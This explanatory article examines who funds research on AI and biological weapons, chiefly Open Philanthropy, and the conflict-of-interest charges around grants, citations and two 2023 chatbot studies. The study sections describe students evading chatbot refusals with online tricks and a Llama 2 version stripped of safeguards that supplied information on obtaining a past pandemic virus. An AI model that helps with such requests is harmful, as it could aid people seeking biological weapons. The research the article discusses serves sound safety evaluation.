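# Funding and conflict-of-interest charges in research on AI and biological weapons

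## Who funds research on AI and biological weapons

Researchers who study AI and biological weapons examine whether AI models could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and what developers and governments should do about it. The field is small and grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Private philanthropy has paid for much of the research, chiefly the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2023, reporters, legislators and independent critics have charged that this money shaped what researchers studied, what they found and what the US government did in response. The funder and the organisations it supports reject the charge.

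Biological weapons have been hard to make, usually requiring specialist training, practical laboratory skill and much trial and error. The fear behind the research is that AI could make this work easier. A chatbot trained on the scientific literature can explain a paper, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an experiment failed, for anyone who asks. In a call for biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons. Sceptics answer that the information was already on the internet and that laboratory skill is the harder part.

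An uplift study tries to settle that disagreement by experiment. Uplift is the extra help an AI model gives someone attempting a harmful biological task, compared with what they could do without it. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model and the internet or, in the control group, the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, often a planning exercise or a harmless stand-in for laboratory work, and experts score the results. If the AI users average 6 points out of 10 and the control group averages 5, the measured uplift is one point. Without a control group, researchers can establish that a model gives out worrying information, but not that it adds anything beyond what a search engine provides. Even with a control group, a one-point gap among a few dozen people may be chance, and someone has to decide how large a gap would matter.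 Who funded the study matters because such choices leave room for judgement.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Tuna, his wife, chairs Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so the same grant often appears in both organisations' databases and in US tax filings.

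Both organisations are close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises preventing global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and accidents with advanced AI. Open Philanthropy mostly funds work in other fields, such as malaria, lead poisoning, housing policy and farm animal welfare. According to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, Good Ventures held about $7.9 billion in 2024 and made 493 grants that year totalling $357.5 million. One of those grants was $22 million for bed nets.

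Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the change as a move from serving mainly one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, to advising many donors. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Other donors had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. The organisation also turned its programme areas, including biosecurity, into funds that any large donor can join, which makes future grants harder to trace to a particular donor. Nearly all the controversy, though, concerns earlier grants, which Good Ventures usually funded.

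### Other funders

The field has had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, which spent money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, listed biosecurity and AI among its causes in 2022 and shut down that November when the exchange collapsed. Sentinel Bio, a newer grantmaker, works only on preventing catastrophic pandemics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund granted about $1 million in 2025 to the technology and security centre at RAND, an American policy research institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an entry in an online index of grants.

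AI companies also fund this research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tests AI models, and Faculty AI, a British firm working on automated tests for biosecurity risks. Governments commission research from outside bodies and test models in their own institutes, the best known of which is Britain's AI Security Institute. Foundations' filings do not include this public spending, so grant records alone are not enough to calculate Open Philanthropy's share of the field's funding.

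### The grants

The table covers eight organisations that recur in the dispute. Most figures come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A few come from tax filings, Longterm Wiki, or *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the October 2023 Politico investigation by Brendan Bordelon that brought the subject to wide notice. The totals are minimums because they include only the listed awards, and several recipients had other grants.

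| Recipient | Awards | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation, policy research institute | Eight gifts, April 2023 to September 2025 (itemised further down) | $56.0m | See the RAND table |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55m (January 2019); $8m (January 2021); $38.92m (August 2021) | $101.9m | Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy |
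| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, university centre on epidemics and biosecurity | $16m (January 2017); $20.19m (September 2019); $3.91m for doctoral students (after February 2020); $86,981 (2024) | $40.2m | Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy |
| SecureBio, biosecurity nonprofit | $4m (November 2024); $3.43m (February 2025); $1.42m and $0.57m (undated) | $9.4m | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
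| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in government | Nearly $3m (2022); $11.84m (2023) | About $14.8m | Politico; tax filings |
| Center for AI Safety, research and advocacy nonprofit | $5.2m (late 2022) | $5.2m | Politico |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), policy research institute | $2.5m (October 2024) | $2.5m | Good Ventures |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), nonprofit working on nuclear and biological dangers | A grant to its biosecurity programme (2023) | Amount not established | Longterm Wiki |

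The awards with known amounts total roughly $230 million, less than 6 percent of the $4 billion the couple had given by late 2025. Much of that money went to work other than research on AI and biological weapons. CSET works mostly on AI and national security, with considerable attention to China. The largest Johns Hopkins awards date from 2017 and 2019, years before the first uplift study of a chatbot, and SecureBio's $3.43 million went to a programme that looks for new pathogens by genetic sequencing. None of the ten awards on Good Ventures' list of biosecurity grants from September 2024 to March 2025 has AI in its title. Those awards total $23.3 million and include $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The funder's grants built institutions and careers in biosecurity and AI policy, and when chatbots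 arrived, many of the people equipped to study the overlap already worked at places the funder supported.

Some of the sums differ from those in press reports. CSET announced in 2021 that its main funder was adding $42 million, and Politico used that figure, but Open Philanthropy lists $38.92 million for August 2021. The $3.1 million gap has no published explanation. CSET also put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, and thanked the Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself alongside Open Philanthropy. The original $55 million and the $42 million add up to only $97 million, so the total must include other money, most likely the $8 million of January 2021. Good Ventures lists the 2019 award to Johns Hopkins at $19.5 million, about $700,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure.

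Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, 39 percent of it from a single Good Ventures payment. Another 58 percent came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. Individuals direct charitable gifts from these accounts, but tax filings list the manager, not the individual. Open Philanthropy's share could therefore be 39 percent or much more. The nearly $3 million from 2022 paid for the first group of fellows while Horizon was still being set up, and it may not have passed through Horizon's own accounts.

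### The RAND total

These figures need careful reading, as the awards to RAND show. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET and then a technology adviser in the Biden White House. Seven of the eight awards below were discretionary gifts, which the recipient's leader can allocate and which are not tied to a named study. For each gift, Open Philanthropy describes on its website how Matheny chose to use the money.

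| Award date | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | Technology policy training; a research fund | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $14m | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy; date from Politico |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | Training; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre; a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $5m | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
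| 2024 | $2.5m | Technology policy training; a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6m | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10m over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |

Open Philanthropy's AI programme gave RAND $16 million in two technology policy gifts in 2023, and later awards brought its giving to RAND to $42 million. A different Open Philanthropy team, led by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, made the biosecurity gift, whose size is disputed. Bordelon reported $10 million in October 2023, Open Philanthropy's page lists $14 million, and a figure of $16.5 million has also circulated. RAND's total from Open Philanthropy is therefore between $52 million and $58.5 million.

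Tax filings only partly settle the question. Good Ventures reported nine payments to RAND for 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. One payment in 2023 was for exactly $10 million, which supports Bordelon's figure for the original gift. The April and October 2023 gifts also match payments to the dollar, as do the 2024 gifts of $5 million and $2.5 million. The other four payments have no obvious match: one of $2.5 million, one of $2 million, and one of $666,667 in each year. If the $666,667 payments are instalments of a $2 million supplement spread over three years, then the $10 million, the supplement and the $2 million payment total $14 million, and adding the unmatched $2.5 million gives $16.5 million.

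The amounts add up, but that may be a coincidence. The $2 million could also be the first third of the $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures labelled all nine payments "general support". Later additions to a $10 million gift are the most likely explanation, but no public document confirms them.

Good Ventures paid 79 percent of the $50 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024. That percentage covers only grants from foundations and other nonprofits, not the government contracts that have long supplied most of RAND's income. Open Philanthropy provided most of RAND's philanthropic money, and that money mattered most in the few programmes Matheny spent it on.

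### Conflict of interest, selection and steering

Someone has a conflict of interest when a second interest could bias their professional judgement, whether or not it does. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a conflict if the funder is known to hold a view on the question, and so does an evaluator whose client built the model being tested. Having a conflict does not imply misconduct, so it is much easier to prove that a conflict existed than that it changed anything.

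Funding can affect a field through selection or steering, which are hard to tell apart from outside. In a selection effect, a funder pays people who already hold a view, so the view is heard more even though nobody has changed their mind. In a steering effect, the money changes what researchers study, find or say. If funded researchers rate the danger from chatbots higher than unfunded ones do, either effect could explain the gap, but the funder might also be good at finding researchers who are right.

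Open Philanthropy has been fairly candid about how it chooses grantees. In its case for the first CSET grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it described Matheny as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said that he broadly shared its approach to doing good. It also noted that Helen Toner, one of the centre's founding staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy. On the same page, it worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful rules, a concern that fits poorly with the picture of a funder bent on regulation.

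RAND's spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Bordelon that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET's Tessa Baker said the centre had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Both statements could be true and funders could still shape the research through their choice of grantees, because a funder that has chosen a like-minded director has little need to interfere afterwards.

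Telling selection from steering requires evidence about what people would have done without the money. Dated writings can help. A scientist who warned of AI-assisted weapons before receiving a grant was probably selected, while one who took up the subject or changed position soon after the money arrived may have been steered. Comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out would provide stronger evidence, since the two groups should have started with similar views. The most direct evidence would be documents, such as a contract giving the funder a say over publication, comments from its staff on a draft, or a study plan that changed after a meeting. Such documents are scarcer for discretionary gifts because the funder doesn't approve study proposals. The relevant decisions would instead be in the recipient's internal records, in this case RAND's record of which projects Matheny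 paid for and who advised him.

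## Whether funding decided which risks biosecurity researchers studied

A funder can change what a field studies without asking for particular projects. For example, a foundation might enter a field of a hundred experienced researchers, most of whom depend on one government contract after another, and offer larger and more flexible grants than anyone else. If it published its priorities and a list of its awards, directors with salaries to pay would propose work that fit. The people they hired for that work would go on to train students, review papers and advise officials. Researchers studying lower-priority subjects, such as accidents in ordinary laboratories, would lose colleagues to the better-funded work and struggle to replace them. After ten years, the field may have quite different priorities.

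A foundation's funding can draw researchers away from older subjects only if the foundation supplies a large part of the money and experienced researchers are scarce. If new money mainly attracts new people, the older subjects need not shrink.

### The funder's share of the field

Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity funding depends on how broadly the field is defined. An informal estimate from within effective altruism puts philanthropic spending on biosecurity at about $1 billion a year worldwide, most of it for vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each give more than $300 million of that. Open Philanthropy ranks between fourth and eighth, and funders linked to effective altruism together supply about 4 percent. Governments spend far more than any of these funders.

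For work on the very worst pandemics, however, the same estimator guessed that funders linked to effective altruism provide 80 percent or more of the philanthropic money, though governments probably still spend more. Neither percentage comes from audited accounts, and both depend on how projects are classified, since a surveillance network that would catch a global catastrophe early would also catch an ordinary outbreak. Longterm Wiki lists more than 140 biosecurity grants from the funder, worth over $260 million. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received close to a fifth of that sum, including a $10 million renewal in 2023.

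Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of philanthropic funding in the related field of AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, and Coefficient Giving has occasionally matched other donors' gifts to help them diversify.

A single donor that takes up a subject others neglect can be expected to provide a large share of its funding, so a large share does not prove that the donor has done harm. One former senior US policymaker, interviewed for a study of philanthropy in this area, thought that nobody would pay for the work without philanthropists.

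### The allegation at Johns Hopkins

The most specific charge comes from Nancy Connell, a microbiologist who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. She told Politico's Brendan Bordelon, for a December 2023 article, that her superiors there pressed researchers towards "global catastrophic biological risks" to secure grants. The term covers biological events that could harm the human species as a whole or radically change the course of civilisation, whether they begin in nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack.

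The Center answered that its work predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, made in 2016, and was not directed at existential threats (threats to humanity's survival). Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also replied. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) had already explained publicly and in detail why the funder gave the Center $16 million.

That record supports part of the Center's answer. The Center was founded in 1998, and Open Philanthropy praised several pieces of its earlier work, including a 2005 exercise in which former officials responded to an imagined smallpox attack and a 2015 study in which experts disagreed considerably about the likelihood of bioterrorism. Both organizations date Open Philanthropy's first support to October 2016. Connell published a commentary on global catastrophic biological risks in the journal *Health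 Security* in 2017, so she was familiar with the idea. But she could write about these risks without agreeing that they should come first, so the commentary does little to weaken her account.

Other parts of the record fit Connell's account better. Open Philanthropy wrote that biosecurity researchers had recently done little or no work on global catastrophic risks, and that the Center gave these risks a lower priority than the funder did. It listed this difference as a risk to the grant, because the Center might choose projects that the funder would not ideally have chosen. But it was "not particularly concerned", because it planned to identify priority projects together with the Center. The Center planned to devote about a third of its total funding and staff time to catastrophic risks. It supplied a list of possible projects, and the funder intended to advise on how to rank them. Center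 staff reviewed this account before Open Philanthropy published it.

This is direct evidence that the funder wanted more work on catastrophic risks and expected a say in discussions of what to study, but it is not evidence that the funder gave orders. The grant was mostly unrestricted, and Open Philanthropy expected it to make the Center more independent, because reliance on government contracts had limited which projects the staff could pursue. Still, a director who plans to devote a third of the Center's time to one subject has to find people to do the work, and a researcher who preferred another subject could reasonably experience that as pressure. Connell's charge is against her superiors, so it could be true even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever spoke to her.

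Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security came to about $5.3 million a year if spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy expected it to raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million, and would then have supplied about two-thirds of the Center's income. About $1.5 million a year was meant to pay for staff time, so that researchers could stop taking on projects they considered less important. The Center's director, Tom Inglesby, predicted a "transformative impact on our work" in the Center's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security*.

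The same budget suggests that work on catastrophes could have grown without taking money from general preparedness. Two-thirds of $8 million is $5.3 million, as much as the Center had previously spent on everything. It is harder to know whether general preparedness also kept its most experienced people, because the published plan did not assign staff to projects.

The Center's other claim, that its work was not directed at existential threats, depends partly on how "existential" is defined. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but would not threaten the survival of the species. The Center had also set aside two-thirds of its time for ordinary health security. But some of its funded work explicitly addressed existential risk. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, a project funded by Open Philanthropy, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues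 (2019) studied how to persuade people to take global catastrophic biological risks seriously. The team interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, then examined how scientists had warned about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change, which it treated as cases of "catastrophic or existential" risk. The intended readers included philanthropists who wanted their giving on existential risk to achieve more.

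The interviews also give some idea of how the wider field saw the subject soon after the large grants began. The experts had no common definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza, while those who knew recent biotechnology warned that engineered pathogens could be a greater threat to humanity. Some disliked the term because they thought it might divide rich countries from poor ones, since it usually leaves out the endemic diseases that poorer countries already live with. Schoch-Spana and colleagues published these objections in a report that Open Philanthropy had paid for, so grantees evidently had some freedom to express doubts about the funder's favoured category. They did not recommend dropping the cause, but advised its advocates to speak of "pandemics", a word people already understood, and to point out the everyday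 benefits of preparing for the worst.

Researchers who worry about engineered pathogens have much more reason to study chatbots than those who worry mainly about the next influenza pandemic, because chatbots might enable more people to make such a pathogen. Funding for catastrophic risks in 2017 could therefore have made AI research in 2023 more likely.

### Researchers who would not give their names

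Bordelon's article also quoted biosecurity researchers who spoke anonymously and said they feared losing funds. One, based in Washington, called the spread of funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat cited the remark the following month when it asked AI executives and policy specialists about the movement's influence.

Anonymous testimony is useful but limited. The reporter knows who is speaking and can judge whether they were in a position to know. Readers can't tell whether a speaker held a grant, had just lost one or competed with people who did, or how many others would agree. The quotations show that some people in the field were afraid to criticise the funder openly, but not that the funder has ever punished a critic. Fear can still alter research without any punishment, because a scientist who expects to lose money may drop a proposal without the funder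 ever learning of it.

In 2019 a writer sympathetic to effective altruism gave a similar account, based on private conversations with biosecurity researchers. The researchers were pleased to have a major new funder but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which research was easiest to fund. The grants had brought new people into the field and redirected some established researchers towards catastrophic risks. The people the writer spoke to considered those risks a valid concern, but not one that should overwhelm everything else. The account is second-hand, and the writer withheld details so that people would keep speaking freely. But it predates both ChatGPT and Politico's reporting, so the later controversy cannot have prompted it.

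### Grantees who report no pressure

Other recipients say the funder left them alone. An employee of a research organisation that Open Philanthropy supported wrote that, in a year and a half there, they could not recall the funder requesting specific work, or colleagues choosing a subject because they thought the funder would like it. When money was tied to a project, the organisation had usually proposed it. The employee remembered one exception, a set of case studies on safety standards that Holden Karnofsky, then one of the funder's leaders, had commissioned.

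Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that the institute depends on diversity of thought and is "not set up" for anyone to push an ideological agenda. He had publicly called the philosophical arguments around effective altruism a distraction from AI policy, and he said in the interview that its ideas were not particularly helpful. His comments are some evidence that staff at a large grantee could disagree with the movement on the record. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also describes its research as independent. Its *Who We Are* lists the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and Coefficient Giving as supporters, but does not give each one's share of the funding.

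These accounts and Connell's can both be true. Suppose a funder favours one subject and two groups apply for grants. The first group already works on that subject, wins a grant and carries on as before. Its members will say, correctly, that nobody told them what to do. The second group works on something else. It may be turned down, or its director may promise to take up the favoured subject and then ask reluctant staff to do the work. Only the second group will feel any pressure. This selection effect produces both satisfied grantees and disappointed applicants, but the disappointed applicants rarely appear in a funder's published list of awards.

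One would expect friction at Johns Hopkins, because the funder had written that the Center's priorities differed from its own. Many AI policy organisations were closer to the funder's views from the start, so testimony from their staff is weak evidence of what happens when views diverge. The head of one AI safety organisation that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support wrote that the funder never states its limits, leaving grantees to guess them, and that those who guess wrongly receive less and less. The writer admitted to speculating and had an obvious grievance. But the claim would be hard to refute with grant agreements, since an unspoken limit would not appear in one.

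Selection is likely because so few people are involved. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argued in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that reducing the risk of human extinction could be a better use of money than reducing smaller biological risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie had already published this view when he joined Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the Center's 2019 grant. Jaime Yassif, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the 2017 grant, moved to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose biosecurity programme Open Philanthropy also funded. Such moves are common in small fields, where few people have the right expertise, but they mean that a researcher who disagrees with the shared priority may have the same few people as grantmakers, colleagues and reviewers.

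### The dispute over priorities

If catastrophic risks deserved more attention, then moving researchers towards them helped the field. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued from expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical example, a programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, or about a million lives if one also counts a trillion people who might live in future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made rough estimates of the actual risk and concluded that, even on conservative assumptions, work against extinction could be more cost-effective than existing biosecurity work.

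In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, responded to Gates's warnings about bioterrorism. She thought terrorists lacked both the ability and the motive to use powerful biological weapons, and that talk of bioterrorism drew attention away from states. Two years later, in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she argued that Open Philanthropy's money was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity and directing it at a narrow and extremely unlikely part of the problem. She also argued that the funder had become powerful faster than scholars could examine its effects, and that heavy investment in one area might change the field's thinking irreversibly.

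The expected-value argument was built for improbable events, so the improbability of a catastrophe does not by itself defeat it. One weakness is that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. If the true figure is a thousand times lower than the estimate, the benefit is a thousand times smaller too. The result depends just as much on the weight given to future people, an ethical choice on which public health specialists have no special authority. In reply to Lentzos, one defender of Open Philanthropy suggested that the better question was whether it should also fund work on other biological risks. Doing so would solve the shortage of money but would do less about the shortage of senior researchers, who take many years to train.

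A focus on catastrophe does not always exclude the subjects that critics want studied. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written in the catastrophic-risk tradition, discusses how to dissuade states from developing biological weapons. Lentzos feared that philanthropists would crowd out research on this danger.

Lentzos gave few concrete examples of research subjects that had declined, as readers of her essay noticed. Some proposed that Open Philanthropy pay for an outside study of its influence, or that someone survey leading biosecurity researchers. A researcher could also compare what the Johns Hopkins Center published before and after 2016 with the output of similar centres that Open Philanthropy did not support. If work on catastrophic risks increased only at the funded centres, and work on other subjects decreased there, Connell's account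 would gain considerable support. If all the centres changed in the same way, a shared cause, such as new biotechnology or the Covid-19 pandemic, would be more likely.

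## Whether funding shaped the design and citation of the 2023 chatbot studies

A funder that leaves the choice of topic to researchers could still influence how they design a study and how other grantees use the results. The most detailed charge of this kind concerns two small experiments from 2023, in which volunteers asked chatbots how someone might obtain a dangerous virus. The pseudonymous essayist 1a3orn argued in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that neither experiment could show whether chatbots add to the danger. 1a3orn also wrote that policy papers cited such work as evidence anyway, and that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the papers the essayist considered bad.

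The argument was about open-source AI models. A developer who open-sources a model publishes its weights, the numerical values set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A company that keeps the weights private can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. But open models let outsiders inspect AI systems, and they make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. 1a3orn feared that governments would ban open models because of weak evidence about biological weapons.

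### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that open models make biological weapons more likely. Under the substitution test, a chatbot adds to the danger only if it provides information that people could not easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder, for example, does little good when an encyclopedia already explains it. Under the blocker test, a lack of information must also be a serious obstacle to making the weapon. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn reasoned that if some other obstacle made up 99.9 percent of the difficulty, a chatbot could remove only the remaining 0.1 percent.

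One reader objected to the substitution test, arguing that small inconveniences deter people and that a chatbot could therefore increase the danger even if every fact it gave were already online. The objection is fair, but researchers can address it within the test by measuring how much time and effort a chatbot saves, not just whether the information exists elsewhere.

The arithmetic behind the blocker test is weaker, because the chances of getting past each obstacle often multiply. Suppose one in ten people who attempt a project can find the right information, and one in a thousand of those can do the practical work. One attempt in 10,000 then succeeds. If a chatbot gave everyone the information, and the people who had lacked it were as skilled as the rest, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, which is ten times as many, even though the practical work would still be much the harder part.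 Evidence that laboratory work is difficult is therefore a reason to think the total danger is limited, but it doesn't show that better information would make no difference.

### The classroom exercise

The earlier experiment took place in June 2023 or shortly before, in Safeguarding the Future, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, leaving out anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Each group had an hour to use GPT-4, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate viruses and gave guidance on how a person might try to obtain them. Some chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got around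 the refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third group encountered no refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents accessible to many people, including laboratory novices, once scientists had credibly identified the agents. Their study had only about ten participants, no control group and no detailed records. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

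The researchers did not hide the missing comparison. In their methods section they called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. But the methods section comes at the end, and the abstract does not mention the omission.

Soice and colleagues recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data, and that companies screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They did not call for a ban on open models. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the study, was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops screening for DNA orders. His affiliation was another possible conflict of interest, which 1a3orn's funding tree omits.

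### The hackathon

In October 2023 Esvelt's group reported a larger experiment on what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people in the Boston area. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in a related field. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers picked this virus partly because they thought it was unlikely to cause another pandemic.

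Participants could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published that July. One version still had its safeguards. Outside developers had altered the other to answer anything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. The researchers told participants to make their pretended malicious purpose obvious, and 11 of the 17 followed that instruction closely.

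The safeguarded version nearly always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers scored the chat logs against a checklist of key information that they drew up privately. No participant obtained everything needed, though one came very close. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves, and it could supply the answer. They estimated that the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Critics pointed out that a user who can do that already has some expertise.

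The hackathon did compare a model with safeguards to the same model without them. This was a sensible test of whether safeguards on open models last, and the result was clear. Removing them had cost about $200, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta spent training the original model. But nobody attempted the task using only the internet, so the study could not measure uplift.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that they were not claiming the information was otherwise unattainable. They argued that language models save people effort, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. 1a3orn replied by imagining a world in which nobody had invented internet search until 2020, where researchers could use almost the same words to argue against Google. The comparison shows that the argument depends on how much effort chatbots save, though it doesn't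 prove that chatbots are harmless. A group with only internet access would have helped to measure the effort saved.

### The trail of citations

To find out how policy writers used such research, 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in a prominent paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. In it, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to appear in the near future might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They recommended careful risk assessments, less risky ways of sharing models, common standards for release and government oversight. Besides biological weapons, their concerns included cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance and fraud.

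Several of the citations were background material. Two were to papers on AI systems that carry out chemistry tasks, and one of those systems relied on 17 tools designed by human experts. Another was to a statement from a meeting convened by a group called Helena Biosecurity. 1a3orn found that the statement was based mostly on government documents.

The essayist thought the best evidence came from the AI company Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. It thought this effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two to three years. It did not publish the underlying data. Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's caveat about the size of the effect in one passage, but elsewhere wrote only that the tests had found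 "significant potential for biosecurity risks".

That left two research papers, the classroom exercise and *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). The second is an overview of how language models and specialised biological design tools might each contribute to misuse, and includes no experiment. It leaves open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects, and calls for careful experiments.

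The overview and the Helena statement both cited the classroom exercise, and Seger and colleagues also cited it directly in two places, so three of the references in the GovAI paper traced back to the same one-hour exercise at MIT. A separate Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks made the evidence sound stronger than it was. It cited the exercise to support a statement that chatbots can provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, but Soice and colleagues had reported that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a procedure.

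The hackathon took place too late to be used in the GovAI paper, but Gopal and colleagues cited that paper for the claim that nobody can stop outsiders from removing an open model's safeguards. This citation did little harm, since their own experiment supported the claim.

### The money behind the citations

1a3orn then listed the Open Philanthropy grants connected to the chain. Two of the classroom study's authors worked at SecureBio, which had received about $1.4 million. Helena, a think tank that appeared to be behind the Helena Biosecurity statement, had received half a million dollars, and the overview's author had received $77,000. Over the years, the Center for AI Safety had received at least $4 million and GovAI at least $5 million.

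These sums come to about $11 million, although the essayist wrote of "at least tens of millions". Most of the money went to whole organisations, so it covered much more than the cited papers. The link to the classroom study is indirect, because Soice and colleagues included no funding statement and the essayist inferred the connection from where two of them worked. Gopal and colleagues did thank Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements for funding the hackathon.

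1a3orn offered two explanations. The charitable one was that Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, but the researchers forgot to include a control group and policy writers then overstated their results. The other was that the funder wanted, and got, research just good enough to cite in a footnote in papers that already favoured a ban. 1a3orn added that the truth might lie somewhere in between, since organisations rarely act with a single clear purpose. After criticism from readers, 1a3orn made the ending more tentative.

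Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint in Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which also included Connell's charge. She was angry about a study by researchers whom Open Philanthropy had funded. "All of this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online," she said. Bordelon did not name the study, but his description best fits the classroom exercise. Two biosecurity researchers told him anonymously that they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the danger.

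Raji studies how AI can harm marginalised communities. In October she had told Bordelon, for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She and the funder therefore had competing views of which risks deserved attention. Neither she nor 1a3orn had measured what a novice could find with a search engine in an hour. 1a3orn's confidence came from "a handful of Google searches", and 1a3orn already knew what to look for.

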